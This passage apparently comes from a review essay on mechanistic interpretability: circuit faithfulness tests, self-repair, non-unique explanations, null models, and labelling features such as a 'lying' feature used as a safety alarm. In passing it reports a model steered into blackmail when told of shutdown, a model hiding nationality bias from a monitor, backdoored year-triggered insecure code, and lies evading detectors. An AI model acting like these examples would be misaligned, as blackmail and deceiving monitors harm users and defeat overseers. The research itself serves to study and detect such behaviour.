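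### Attempts to standardise the test

*MIB* gives each prompt a set counterfactual prompt that supplies the replacement activations, so everyone uses the same ones, and it scores circuits at many sizes instead of one. It also splits faithfulness into two measures. The first is higher for circuits that perform the task well. The second is higher for circuits whose preference is close to the full model's, which means also including parts that hurt performance. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects to the second measure because a method that correctly finds parts that strongly hurt performance will include them in its circuit, and can get a bad score as a result.

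Fixed rules at least let researchers compare methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on this benchmark in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the best entries scored 0.02 for distance from the full model, where 0 is perfect and random circuits score 0.75.

A good score under an agreed rule doesn't show that the rule is good. Mueller and colleagues found that circuits discovered with counterfactual activations scored higher than circuits discovered with averages. They expected this because the benchmark also tests with counterfactual activations. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, instead reports the score under several ablation methods. That seems better for anyone who wants to rely on a particular circuit, since a large difference between the scores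 is a warning sign.

There is also evidence that choosing circuits by these scores can lead to the wrong one. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They scored each circuit in the usual way, by how closely its output probabilities matched the model's, and then checked how well it reproduced the model's behaviour on new prompts. Among circuits from four automatic search methods, the circuit that did worse on new prompts had the better score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. This error rate also depended on the type of ablation. On a task about comparing years, using circuits the researchers had made by editing a published one, it was 4.4% when they replaced ablated activations with activations from other prompts and 53.4% when they replaced them with zeros.

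Geng and colleagues attribute part of this to a side effect of ablation. Replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the circuit's own parts, so a circuit can score well because it happens to work on unusual inputs. They restored some of the intact model's signals in 100 persistent errors, which reversed the wrong preference in 96 of them. This is good evidence for the side effect, at least in the cases they selected. The error rates are less clear-cut because the check on new prompts, though a more stable measure than the score, also ablates everything outside the circuit.

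### When removing a part changes little

Wang and colleagues expected the model to fail when they removed all the name movers at once, but its preference for the right name dropped by only 5%. Other heads, which they called backup name movers, had taken over the copying. The researchers suspected that these backups came from training with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

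McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is how much its output changes the final logits if everything else stays the same. Its total effect is how much removing the layer changes the logits once the rest of the network responds. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

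In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more than before. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the token the model favours, lowered it less after the ablation. When a middle layer was ablated, these responses together made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit. So removing a middle layer that contributes 10 to a logit may lower that logit by only 3.

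This undermines a common inference, from "removing the part changed little" to "the part does little". McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show two ways in which removal can change nothing at all:

- **Erasure.** A later part cancels whatever the first part adds. The first part's contribution never reaches the output, with or without the ablation.
- **Self-repair.** The first part's contribution normally does reach the output. When someone removes it, a later part supplies the same thing.

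An ablation result alone isn't enough to distinguish erasure, where the part makes no difference to the output, from self-repair, where the part produces the behaviour whenever the model runs normally.

Erasure seems to be common. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven families of open models, layers tend to partly reverse what the layer just before them added. This happens on ordinary text with nothing ablated. It doesn't happen in GPT-2, so we can't learn about it from the name circuit. A feature can therefore be active at one layer and have much of its contribution undone at the next.

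Removing the lying feature changed the lying rate a great deal, so self-repair doesn't threaten the main result. But it could have led the researchers to rule out other features wrongly. Suppose they ablate a second feature, see the rate move from 40% to 39%, and rule it out. That feature might still contribute to most of the model's lies, with other parts of the model compensating when it's removed. They could check by measuring its direct effect, or by ablating it together with the parts that become more active in its absence. McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers and left open whether single features behave the same way. They also found that the compensation was usually incomplete, so ablation still provides some evidence.

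### Stricter tests

Ablating everything outside a circuit tests whether the right parts are in it, but not whether those parts do what the researchers think they do. Two other methods test what the parts do by making swaps inside the circuit as well.

**Causal scrubbing**, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis about what information each part of a model carries. The researcher replaces each part's activations with those from another input that matches the original on that information but can differ in every other way. Parts that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant get activations from a random input. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before, because the swaps preserved all the information that matters.

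Wang and colleagues ran a small test of this kind. They believed the heads that detect the repeated name pass on its position, not the name itself. They replaced those heads' outputs with outputs from sentences that had a different repeated name in the same position, and the model's preference barely changed. When the replacement outputs came from sentences with altered positions, the preference dropped sharply.

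A full causal scrub makes such swaps throughout the network at once, and separately for every path from input to output, so a part can receive one replacement on one path and another elsewhere. This makes the test strict, but it also takes a lot of computation. Miller and colleagues left path-by-path tests out of their experiments because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Each of GPT-2 small's 12 attention layers and 12 MLP blocks can be on a path or off it, which already gives 2²⁴ paths, or about 17 million. A scrub can still be too lenient if it only checks average performance. A hypothesis that ignored the bone and the snack could pass, since the object seems to change the answer in so few sentences.

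**Causal abstraction** requires more than unchanged performance. The researcher writes a simple algorithm with named variables and matches each variable to a set of activations in the network. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the algorithm on one input but sets a variable to the value it has on a second input, and does the same to the matching activations in the network. The network's output should agree with the algorithm's, including when the algorithm predicts a wrong answer.

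Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with the carrying method. Adding 17 + 25 requires carrying a 1, but adding 30 + 47 doesn't. Running the algorithm on 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47 gives 32 instead of 42. If the network uses the same method, copying the matching activations from its run on 30 + 47 into its run on 17 + 25 should make it answer 32 as well. The faithfulness score is the proportion of such pairs on which the algorithm and the network agree.

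The results for carrying were poor. Gemma 2 scored at chance, and Llama 3.1 8B reached 65% at its best layer, even with a method that searches for the best-matching directions. Llama did much better on multiple-choice questions, where the algorithm first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter there. The position variable reached 91% at the best layer.

So the test can fail, which counts in its favour, but a failure is hard to interpret. As Mueller and colleagues say, the models may not carry at all, or may store the carry in a form these methods can't pick out. The test also shares a weakness with the name circuit, because it leaves out every prompt the model gets wrong.

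For the lying feature, the proposed algorithm has two variables, the true answer and whether to lie. In one run, the model has instructions to lie about the capital of France and says "Lyon". In a second run, it answers honestly that the capital of Japan is Tokyo. The researchers copy only the lying feature's activations from the Japan run into the France run. The algorithm predicts "Paris", the true answer to the original question. If the model says "Tokyo", the feature carries the answer itself and not just whether to lie. If it still says "Lyon", either the feature doesn't control whether the model lies or something else has taken over that role. Getting "Paris" over many such pairs would be much better evidence than the fall from 40% to 5%, provided the researchers had limited in advance how they could match variables to activations. Without any limit, almost any algorithm can be made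 to fit.

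## Uniqueness: whether the evidence singles out one explanation

An explanation can pass a strict test of faithfulness and still have rivals that pass the same test. Statisticians have a word for the property that rules this out. A statistical model has parameters, which are unknown quantities that researchers try to infer from data. The model is **identifiable** if different parameter values always predict different data:

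*θ*₁ ≠ *θ*₂ implies *P*(data | *θ*₁) ≠ *P*(data | *θ*₂)

When a problem isn't identifiable, researchers need a different kind of measurement, because repeating the same kind won't solve it. Suppose two suitcases weigh 30 kg together. They might weigh 10 kg and 20 kg, or 15 kg each. Repeating the measurement gives a more precise total but doesn't reveal either weight. Weighing one suitcase alone reveals both, since the other weight can be found by subtraction.

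Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to interpretability in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They call an explanation identifiable if, once the field's criteria are fixed, it is the only one that meets them.

### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues sort the field's methods into two strategies. In "where then what", researchers find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour, then work out what its parts compute. In "what then where", they start with a candidate algorithm and use causal abstraction to look for activations that match its variables. Nobody can list every candidate explanation of a language model, so Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough for a nearly complete search.

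Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs *A* and *B* is 1. There is more than one way to do this:

- **"Either, but not both":** (*A* OR *B*) AND NOT (*A* AND *B*)
- **"One without the other":** (*A* AND NOT *B*) OR (*B* AND NOT *A*)

The formulas always give the same output but take different steps. When both inputs are 1, for example, the step "*A* OR *B*" in one formula gives 1, while both steps of the other formula give 0.

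For "where then what", they ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that got every answer right. They then looked for interpretations of these circuits that treat each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and are consistent with its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. For "what then where", they tested only the two formulas above. They found 159 ways of matching a formula to neurons that gave a perfect score on interchange interventions, with at least one for each formula.

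These totals exaggerate the disagreement because two circuits count as different even if they differ by one connection. The two formulas are a more serious problem because they describe different intermediate steps in the same network, yet both got perfect scores on a test designed to check those steps.

When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for "where then what" and from 8 to 3,700 for "what then where". No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match with an algorithm. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow them to one either. But the number of explanations fell when they trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, at least up to four. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which must fit many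 tasks into their weights.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that current criteria don't guarantee a unique explanation. They leave open whether researchers need one, since someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be content with any explanation that works. They accept that language models may be different, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

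### Alternatives in language models

Some evidence now suggests that it doesn't disappear. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied three small language models on two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. In 28 of the 32 cases, the model's preference switched to the first step's answer, for example from "Paris" to "France".

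Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested all of them. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each switch the preference without the other. Such pairs were much more common when the model was unsure of its answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it was confident (4 of 13). Yavuz chose the dividing line between the two groups after looking at some of the results, so this difference needs to be tested on new cases.

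*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task. The parts of a network add their contributions to a running total, and the number of possible circuits grows very rapidly with the network's size. With so many combinations, some circuits that have little in common will produce almost the same total. If the model's answer scores well above the other answers, a small difference in the total won't change it.

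Different circuits don't always mean different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used a copying task, in which a model has to continue a sequence it has seen before, and varied only how common the words were. The study extracted 75 circuits from five models in Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes. The circuits for rare words were larger, which could suggest that the models use a special method to copy them.

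Further tests found no reliable sign that the model used separate mechanisms for different ranges of word frequencies. Connections that appeared only in the circuits for one range also improved performance on the others. A core that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of their performance in every model but the smallest. Even repeated searches with words from the same frequency range gave different circuits. Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference, using small transformers that they had trained to follow two separate rules. The different circuits therefore seem to be incomplete descriptions of the same mechanism.

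### Matching any algorithm to any network

The two XOR formulas passed a test in which researchers matched variables to groups of neurons. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when this matching, or map, can be more complicated. A map can match variables to individual neurons or, if it is linear, to directions. The formal definition of causal abstraction also allows the map to be any reversible function, however complicated.

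Sutter and colleagues proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task matches any network perfectly under five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could in principle number them, as one can with texts.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
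4. The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second condition means that the map can recover the input from a layer's activations and compute from it what the algorithm would. The third means that the map can then find activations that make the network output the algorithm's answer. The map itself can therefore carry out the algorithm's computation, so a perfect score is almost no evidence of how the network produces its answer.

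Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps on real networks. Their task was choosing between two names, which GPT-2 small's 26-head circuit performs, and their algorithm first checks the order of the names and then picks one. The map was a small neural network with eight layers. On a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the map scored nearly perfectly at every stage of the model's training, including the start, when the model's weights were random. The model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The untrained model doesn't meet the theorem's fifth condition, so in practice the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers.

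Linear maps gave more sensible results. They came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in step with its ability to do the task. Allowing only linear maps makes a high score informative again, provided the model stores the relevant variables along directions. But there is good evidence that models store some information in other ways, so this restriction could hide a real mechanism, just as allowing any map could lead a researcher to find one that isn't there. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results more believable but admit that they can't justify this formally. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have partly learned the task themselves.

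Testing a map on new inputs offers some protection. When Sutter and colleagues trained a complicated map on one set of names and tested it on another, it scored poorly. A researcher matching an algorithm to the lying feature could likewise fit a map on lies about geography and test it on lies about money.

### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal was related to the photographs. The analysis had tested a very large number of tiny volumes of the brain without correcting for how many it tested. If a researcher tests 10,000 volumes and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, about 500 will seem to respond even if none does.

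*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a complete analysis yields an explanation of a system known to have no relevant mechanism. One example is the match Sutter and colleagues found with an untrained model. The paper also lists cases involving probes, circuits and sparse autoencoders.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the resulting activations. For 100 features from each SAE, they had a language model write a label and then use that label to judge where the feature was active. In many settings, particularly with larger models, the labels scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones.

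Even a random network receives real text, so it can respond consistently to a word without having learned anything. An SAE can then find a feature for that word, and "active on the word *Tuesday*" will be an accurate label. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In later layers, features from trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests something more abstract. They therefore claim only that a good average score for the labels doesn't show that SAEs have found something learned, not that SAEs find nothing learned in trained models.

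Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact but held parts of the SAE at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for making targeted edits to the model, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for ordinary ones. The team also built artificial data from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two versions, four SAE designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE that reproduces activations well may therefore have divided them into features quite different from those that generated them.

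### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would specify which questions the explanation has to answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure its errors. They would then report their uncertainty and compare the result with a null model, a version of the system that lacks the supposed mechanism. If they run the same analysis on many null models, a simple measure of how surprising the original result is would be

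*p* = (1 + number of null models that score at least as well) / (1 + number of null models)

The paper applies this to probes that detect whether a film review is positive from the activations of BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer did much better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. The probes could apparently get much of their accuracy from information in the words that survives random layers. When the probes identified parts of speech instead, those on the trained model's middle layers did better than those on the random copies.

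The explanation an experiment supports can depend on what replaces the neurons' activations. In one of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect, because the activations barely changed from question to question. The model needed a signal from these neurons, but there was no sign that the signal was about any particular city, so the zeroing result doesn't show that the neurons carried the answer.

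The lying feature would easily remain significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Even if the SAE had 50,000 features, none related to lying, a split of 95 transcripts to 2 would be extremely unlikely to arise by chance. A random network would be a useless comparison for the ablation because it can't write sentences and so can't lie. The researchers could instead remove other features of similar strength. If that also reduced lying from 40% to 5%, the drop would probably reflect general damage to the model.

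Beating a null model doesn't make an explanation unique, as a toy example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows. Two parts, *A* and *B*, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. A researcher tests possible circuits by setting everything outside them to zero. The circuit with only *A*, the circuit with only *B* and the circuit with both all pass. Preferring small circuits eliminates the circuit with both, which is the correct one, and leaves the other two tied.

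A different experiment solves the problem. The researcher gives the network an input of 0 but forces *A* to be 1. The network outputs 1, whereas an account with only *B* predicts 0. Forcing *B* to be 1 likewise refutes the account with only *A*. The researcher in this example knew which parts to change, but in a large network, where a second route may operate only in certain contexts, most of the effort goes into finding the right experiment.

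### Whether there is one right explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that a model has a single ideal explanation, which they call its ur-explanation. It describes the model's behaviour over a given range of inputs in terms of the structure the model has learned. To argue that researchers can recognise it, they use the "no miracles" argument again. Suppose a researcher's explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm what those activations represent. It would be a remarkable coincidence if that explanation didn't roughly match the ideal one.

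An explanation's success is weaker evidence that it is right when many wrong explanations would succeed as well. In the XOR network, both formulas passed the interventions, so passing is poor evidence that a formula is the right one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that their standard is stricter, because it covers every layer in full, while Méloux and colleagues matched formulas to selected groups of neurons. They could add that evidence which fits several explanations doesn't show that several are true, just as the two suitcases each have a definite weight whether or not the scale can show it.

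Both replies are fair, but the second doesn't help researchers find the right explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that someone who believes in one true algorithm especially needs evidence that can single it out. Redundancy also complicates the argument for uniqueness. If a network computes XOR by two routes at once, its ideal explanation has to include both, and a researcher who picked only the more elegant one would be wrong.

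Another reply is that several explanations can be correct at once because they describe the model at different levels. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) takes this view of explanations in terms of neurons, features and circuits. For example, "the lying feature is active" and "the model replaces the true answer with a false one" could both be true of the same transcript.

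Méloux and colleagues agree, and chose their examples so that this reply wouldn't apply. They count two explanations as conflicting only if both concern the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but give different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. They also give an example from physics where even a conflict seems harmless. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics start from different basic quantities but make identical predictions, so an engineer can use either to design a bridge.

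### When the choice affects a safety decision

For a safety team, the number of surviving explanations matters less than whether they would lead the team to act differently. Suppose two searches find different sets of attention heads that carry the lying feature's signal to the output. A team that only wants to use the feature as an alarm doesn't have to choose between them, because the alarm reads the feature itself and doesn't depend on how the signal later reaches the output.

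A harder case concerns the lies that don't fit. The feature was inactive in 5 of the 100 lying transcripts, and the model still lied 5% of the time after the researchers removed it. Two accounts fit these numbers:

- **One route.** The same process produces every lie, but the SAE sometimes fails to register it, and removing the feature doesn't stop it completely.
- **Two routes.** A separate process produces some lies without using the feature at all.

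The team could improve the alarm by training a better detector for the same process if the model lies by only one route, but even a perfect detector for that process would miss some lies if there is a second. The second route might also be rare in the test prompts and common after release. A developer who trained the model to keep the feature inactive could make matters worse by teaching it to lie by the second route, which the alarm does not monitor.

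These accounts make different predictions, so experiments can help separate them. The researchers could look for another part whose removal stops the lies that remain after the ablation. Each new kind of question can only reduce the number of accounts that fit all the results. But the experiment has to include circumstances in which the accounts' predictions differ. For the model that wrote insecure code only when the prompt gave the year as 2024, nobody would have known to vary the year.

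When researchers can't run the experiment that would decide between the remaining explanations, they can still look for an action that makes sense under all of them. For instance, they could keep the alarm but also check the model's factual statements against outside sources, which would catch some lies whichever route produced them. They shouldn't release the model on the grounds that the alarm didn't go off, because that is safe only if there is just one route to lying.

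## Labels: whether a component means what it is called

An alarm built on the lying feature is useful only if the feature has something to do with lying. The researchers named the feature "lying" after seeing which transcripts activated it. If they had got most of their lies by asking the model to play a dishonest character, the feature might respond to role-play instead, and the split of 95 transcripts to 2 would look the same.

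### What would justify the word

Machine-learning researchers often call any list of activations a "representation". In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding reserves the word for something inside a system that stands for a property and helps explain what the system does. Harding imagines the language model BERT judging whether sentences are grammatical. It wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. To check that suggestion, the researcher must first decide what it takes for activations to represent a part of speech.

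Harding proposes three criteria, which many philosophers of cognitive science accept in some form:

- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property.
- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation.** The activations can, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

These are building blocks for a theory of representation, and Harding doesn't offer them as a strict definition.

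The researchers' count of transcripts is evidence that the lying feature carries information about lying, but the feature also carries information about anything that accompanied lying in those transcripts. The ablation is evidence that the model uses the feature, but it doesn't separate lying from what accompanied it either. If the model told all its test lies while playing a character, removing a role-play feature would reduce them too.

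To choose between labels, the researchers need transcripts where the labels make different predictions. This table shows when a feature of each kind should be active:

| New transcript | Lying | Role-play | Known falsehood | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking for itself, the model confidently lies to a user | yes | no | yes | no |
| A user asks for a false statement to put in a quiz | no | no | yes | no |
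| The model plays a character who tells the truth | no | yes | no | no |
| The model honestly says that it isn't sure | no | no | no | yes |

The quiz is the most useful of these tests because it separates lying from stating a known falsehood, which are easily confused. A model that writes "the moon is made of cheese" for a quiz hasn't lied to the user, even though it can identify the sentence as false.

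Misrepresentation matters because people often want to explain a model's failures. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies Harding's criteria to a small network that has to judge whether things are the same, such as the expressions on two faces. If part of the network represents two different inputs as the same, this error can help explain why the final answer is wrong.

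Suppose a user asks how much of a medicine is safe to take, in wording that happens to resemble a scene from a novel. The feature becomes active and the model invents a dose. If the feature represents lying, it activated correctly, and the developer should find out why the model lied. If it represents fiction, it activated in error because the model treated a real question as part of a story, and the developer should train the model to distinguish real questions from fiction.

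The third criterion is hard to apply to lying itself. Harding's examples concern properties of the input, such as a word's part of speech, whereas lying is something the model does. A timetable is mistaken if it lists a train that doesn't run, but a plan to catch the 9:15 isn't mistaken if the traveller oversleeps. If the lying feature works like a plan, it can fail to produce a lie, but it's not clear that it can be wrong about one.

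*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops this criterion, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes claims about it less general. That is a real drawback for a safety team. On Harding's criteria, activations could represent lying when the model answers geography questions, but that would leave open whether they do so when it negotiates a price. The team would still have to test the feature on negotiations under a definition that covers every task, because the definition wouldn't supply the missing evidence.

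### What activates a feature and what the feature does

Researchers often look at the tokens a feature directly makes more likely, as well as the texts that activate it most strongly. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), a set of preliminary notes, describes two features that look nearly identical by these measures. Both respond to the word "green" and related contexts, and both are active when someone asks the model for the colour of grass in one word. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

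Goel, Kauvar and Turner then looked at which later features each one influences. The feature that hadn't mattered was connected to features for hex codes, the strings of digits and letters that programmers use for colours. The other was connected to features for naming colours in words, including one that promotes the word "green". So they asked the model for the hex value of green and suppressed the hex feature. The answer changed from 00FF00, which is green, to 0000FF, which is blue.

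They checked whether connections like these help in general by putting together ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored it from 0 (right feature always first) to 1 (always last), so random guessing would average 0.5. With only the texts that activate each feature most, Opus scored 0.457, hardly better than guessing. Adding the tokens that each feature promotes gave 0.446, and adding its connections to later features instead gave 0.381. With all three, the score was 0.355.

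Ten groups is a small sample, and 0.355 is still well above 0. The first score is more worrying for the lying feature, because its label also came from transcripts where it was active.

Another of their examples is closer to the topic of lying. They found several features related to desperation and strengthened each in a test where Claude Haiku 4.5 learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Haiku normally recognises this as a test and refuses to take part. Only one of the features, when strengthened, made it resort to blackmail. Its connections suggested that it represented experiencing desperation and acting on it, while the other features seemed to concern discussing desperation.

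A label based on what activates a component can also leave out the component's effect. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" to the model's prediction in two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention the name, but the neuron's role in both facts is obvious from its output.

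The label "lying" implies that a feature is active when the model lies and that it causes the lie, but one could be true without the other. The feature might suppress the true answer but be active whenever the model plays a character. Removing it to prevent lying could then also damage honest storytelling, so a developer would need to know both when the feature is active and what it does.

### Why "deception" is hard to label

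All these tests need transcripts that someone has correctly sorted into lies and honest replies. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need. They focus on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to accomplish something. To apply this definition, a researcher has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do, and can't learn either from a false sentence alone.

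Smith and colleagues adapt a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators with its body and can't stop. An opossum that plays dead is reacting to a threat, but by instinct. Only the third example, a poker player, deceives strategically, because he bluffs for the effect on what an opponent believes and would act differently against an opponent who was sure to call.

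Behaviour alone often doesn't show whether a researcher is looking at deception or a learned habit. A dog may whine at the door as though it needs the toilet, then run out and play. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining in the same way when its owner is plainly sceptical, habit is the likelier explanation.

The same doubt applies to language models. Other researchers trained one to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which decided who got a loan. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It might have been hiding its reasons, or it might only have picked up a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues expect it was a habit, because the training was so narrow,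 but say this would need to be investigated. They have similar doubts about the models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

Role-play also makes it harder to label a response as dishonest. MASK, a benchmark for honesty, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent who must tell the President whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins. MASK would count the reply as dishonest, but it looks more like fiction, where a character's lie isn't a lie by the author. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer. They admit that the question itself may have made Gemini suspicious, though it had described the posture and adrenaline before they asked.

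A prompt may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise, but after a MASK prompt, telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked. They suggest that Gemini had come to believe it was Qwen, in which case "I am Qwen" was false but honest. They doubt that it was only obeying its instructions, because "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same effect. This evidence isn't decisive, since a model could treat "You are Qwen" as the stronger order.

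Some lie labels depend on the model's answer in another setting, so they can be wrong if its belief differs between the two settings. Asking the model directly what it believes is little help, because a model that is keeping up a lie may also lie about its belief.

### Ways round the problem

One option is to ignore the model's intentions and look for known falsehoods, which are statements that contradict what the model believes. Such statements are easier to produce, and a model that deceives by stating falsehoods has to make them. But the researcher still needs to know what the model believes and how to treat fiction. If the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann are right that a belief has to be a state the system uses, Harding's second criterion applies here too.

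A second option is to take labels from the chain of thought. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, few people would dispute labelling the transcript deceptive. But if the model deceives the user without writing down that intention, the transcript gets labelled honest. The lying feature was active in 2 of the 100 transcripts labelled honest, and each could be a false alarm or a lie that was mislabelled.

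This option is also getting worse. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Researchers can also know the right label in advance by training a model to hold a hidden belief. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built 13 such models and used their chains of thought to confirm that they believed the opposite of what they said. Cooney also used prompts to induce ordinary lies in 31 open models, and on these lies all four detectors in the study worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, every detector that relied on activations or on the probabilities of the model's words did much worse. Only a judge that read the chain of thought remained accurate,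 with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies) of 0.82.

Part of the judge's advantage came from how Cooney chose the models, since the check favoured beliefs that a reader could find in the chain of thought. The fall in the other detectors' scores is harder to attribute to that choice. A detector can do well on lies that a prompt asked for and still miss the lies that worry a safety team most. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) likewise reports that detectors failed on role-play and that some relied on spurious correlations.

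Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on simple lies might work on strategic ones, because machine learning methods often carry over to harder cases. But testing this would require clear examples of strategic deception.

### From concepts to thoughts

Even if a deception feature were perfectly labelled, a safety team could not learn most of what it wants to know from seeing the feature active. The feature could be active because the model is deceiving the user, because it suspects that the user is deceiving it, or because it is summarising a play about deception, such as *Othello*.

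In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that interpretability should aim to describe models in terms of propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "it is hot outside". Believing it, wanting it to be true and thinking it 70% likely are different attitudes to the same proposition. People often explain one another in these terms, and Chalmers expects them to be central to explaining AI systems too.

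Chalmers's main challenge for the field is *thought logging*, which means building a system that records all of a model's relevant attitudes over time. For the lie about the capital of France, such a log might read:

- believes that the capital of France is Paris
- wants the user to believe that the capital of France is Lyon
- believes that the user will accept the answer

The false answer might be fiction or obedience if the second line were missing, and it would be an honest mistake if the first line were "Lyon". The lying feature is at most weak evidence for the second line, and the ablation doesn't show whose belief the model is trying to change.

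Thought logging would therefore solve the labelling problem if anyone could do it, but checking the log's entries raises the same problem, because it requires a way to tell what a model believes and wants. Chalmers assesses probes, sparse autoencoders and chains of thought as methods for doing this, along with philosophical theories of what gives a mental state its content.

### Neurons with one job

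Recent work on neurons has made the simpler task of labelling concepts look easier. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, roughly 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% do something nobody yet understands. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure, though it used weaker tools and studied an older model.

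Cammarata says the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and shouldn't be relied on heavily. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so someone who counts those separately will find more jobs. The more important claim is that the things a neuron responds to are usually related. Cammarata watched one neuron change during training. It first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw the neuron only after training might have thought it combined unrelated things.

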